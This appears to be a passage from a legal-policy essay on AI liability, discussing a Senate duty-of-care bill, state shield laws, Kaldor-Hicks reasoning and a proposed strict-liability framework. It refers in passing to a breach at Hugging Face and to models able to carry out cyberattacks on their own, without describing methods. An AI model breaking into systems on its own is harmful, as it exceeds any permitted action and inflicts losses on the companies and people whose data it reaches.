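Congress could also remove some of these rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could cancel California's ban on blaming the AI and stop a state from adopting either the ARCH Act or a shield like the one in Illinois.

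The effect on third parties would depend largely on whether they could sue a developer that breached the duty. If they could, the rule would resemble negligence, and they would still bear the harm that careful developers caused. If only the government could enforce the duty, the company, the patient and the families might all end up with less than they have now, even if the government's power to block models made disasters rarer. A Kaldor-Hicks defence would then have to weigh the state-law claims they had lost against the harm the government had prevented.

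After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports, citing Politico. The framework would be compatible with OpenAI's support for SB 3444, since a company can accept liability for break-ins and still want protection from liability for mass deaths. A large developer can also afford the losses from break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while a small competitor might not be able to.

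The case for strict liability is fairly strong for cyberattacks, because the developer decides how to test and contain its models and few outsiders can tell whether it took enough care. If Altman's framework held developers liable regardless of how careful they had been, the hacked company would recover its $2 million. This rule would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test only if the break-ins it prevented would have done more harm than the loss of security research caused by higher costs. The patient would benefit only if the framework covered loss of privacy. OpenAI's policy paper also proposes that governments require deployers and users to secure the systems they control, so a developer might try to make a victim with weak defences bear part of the loss.
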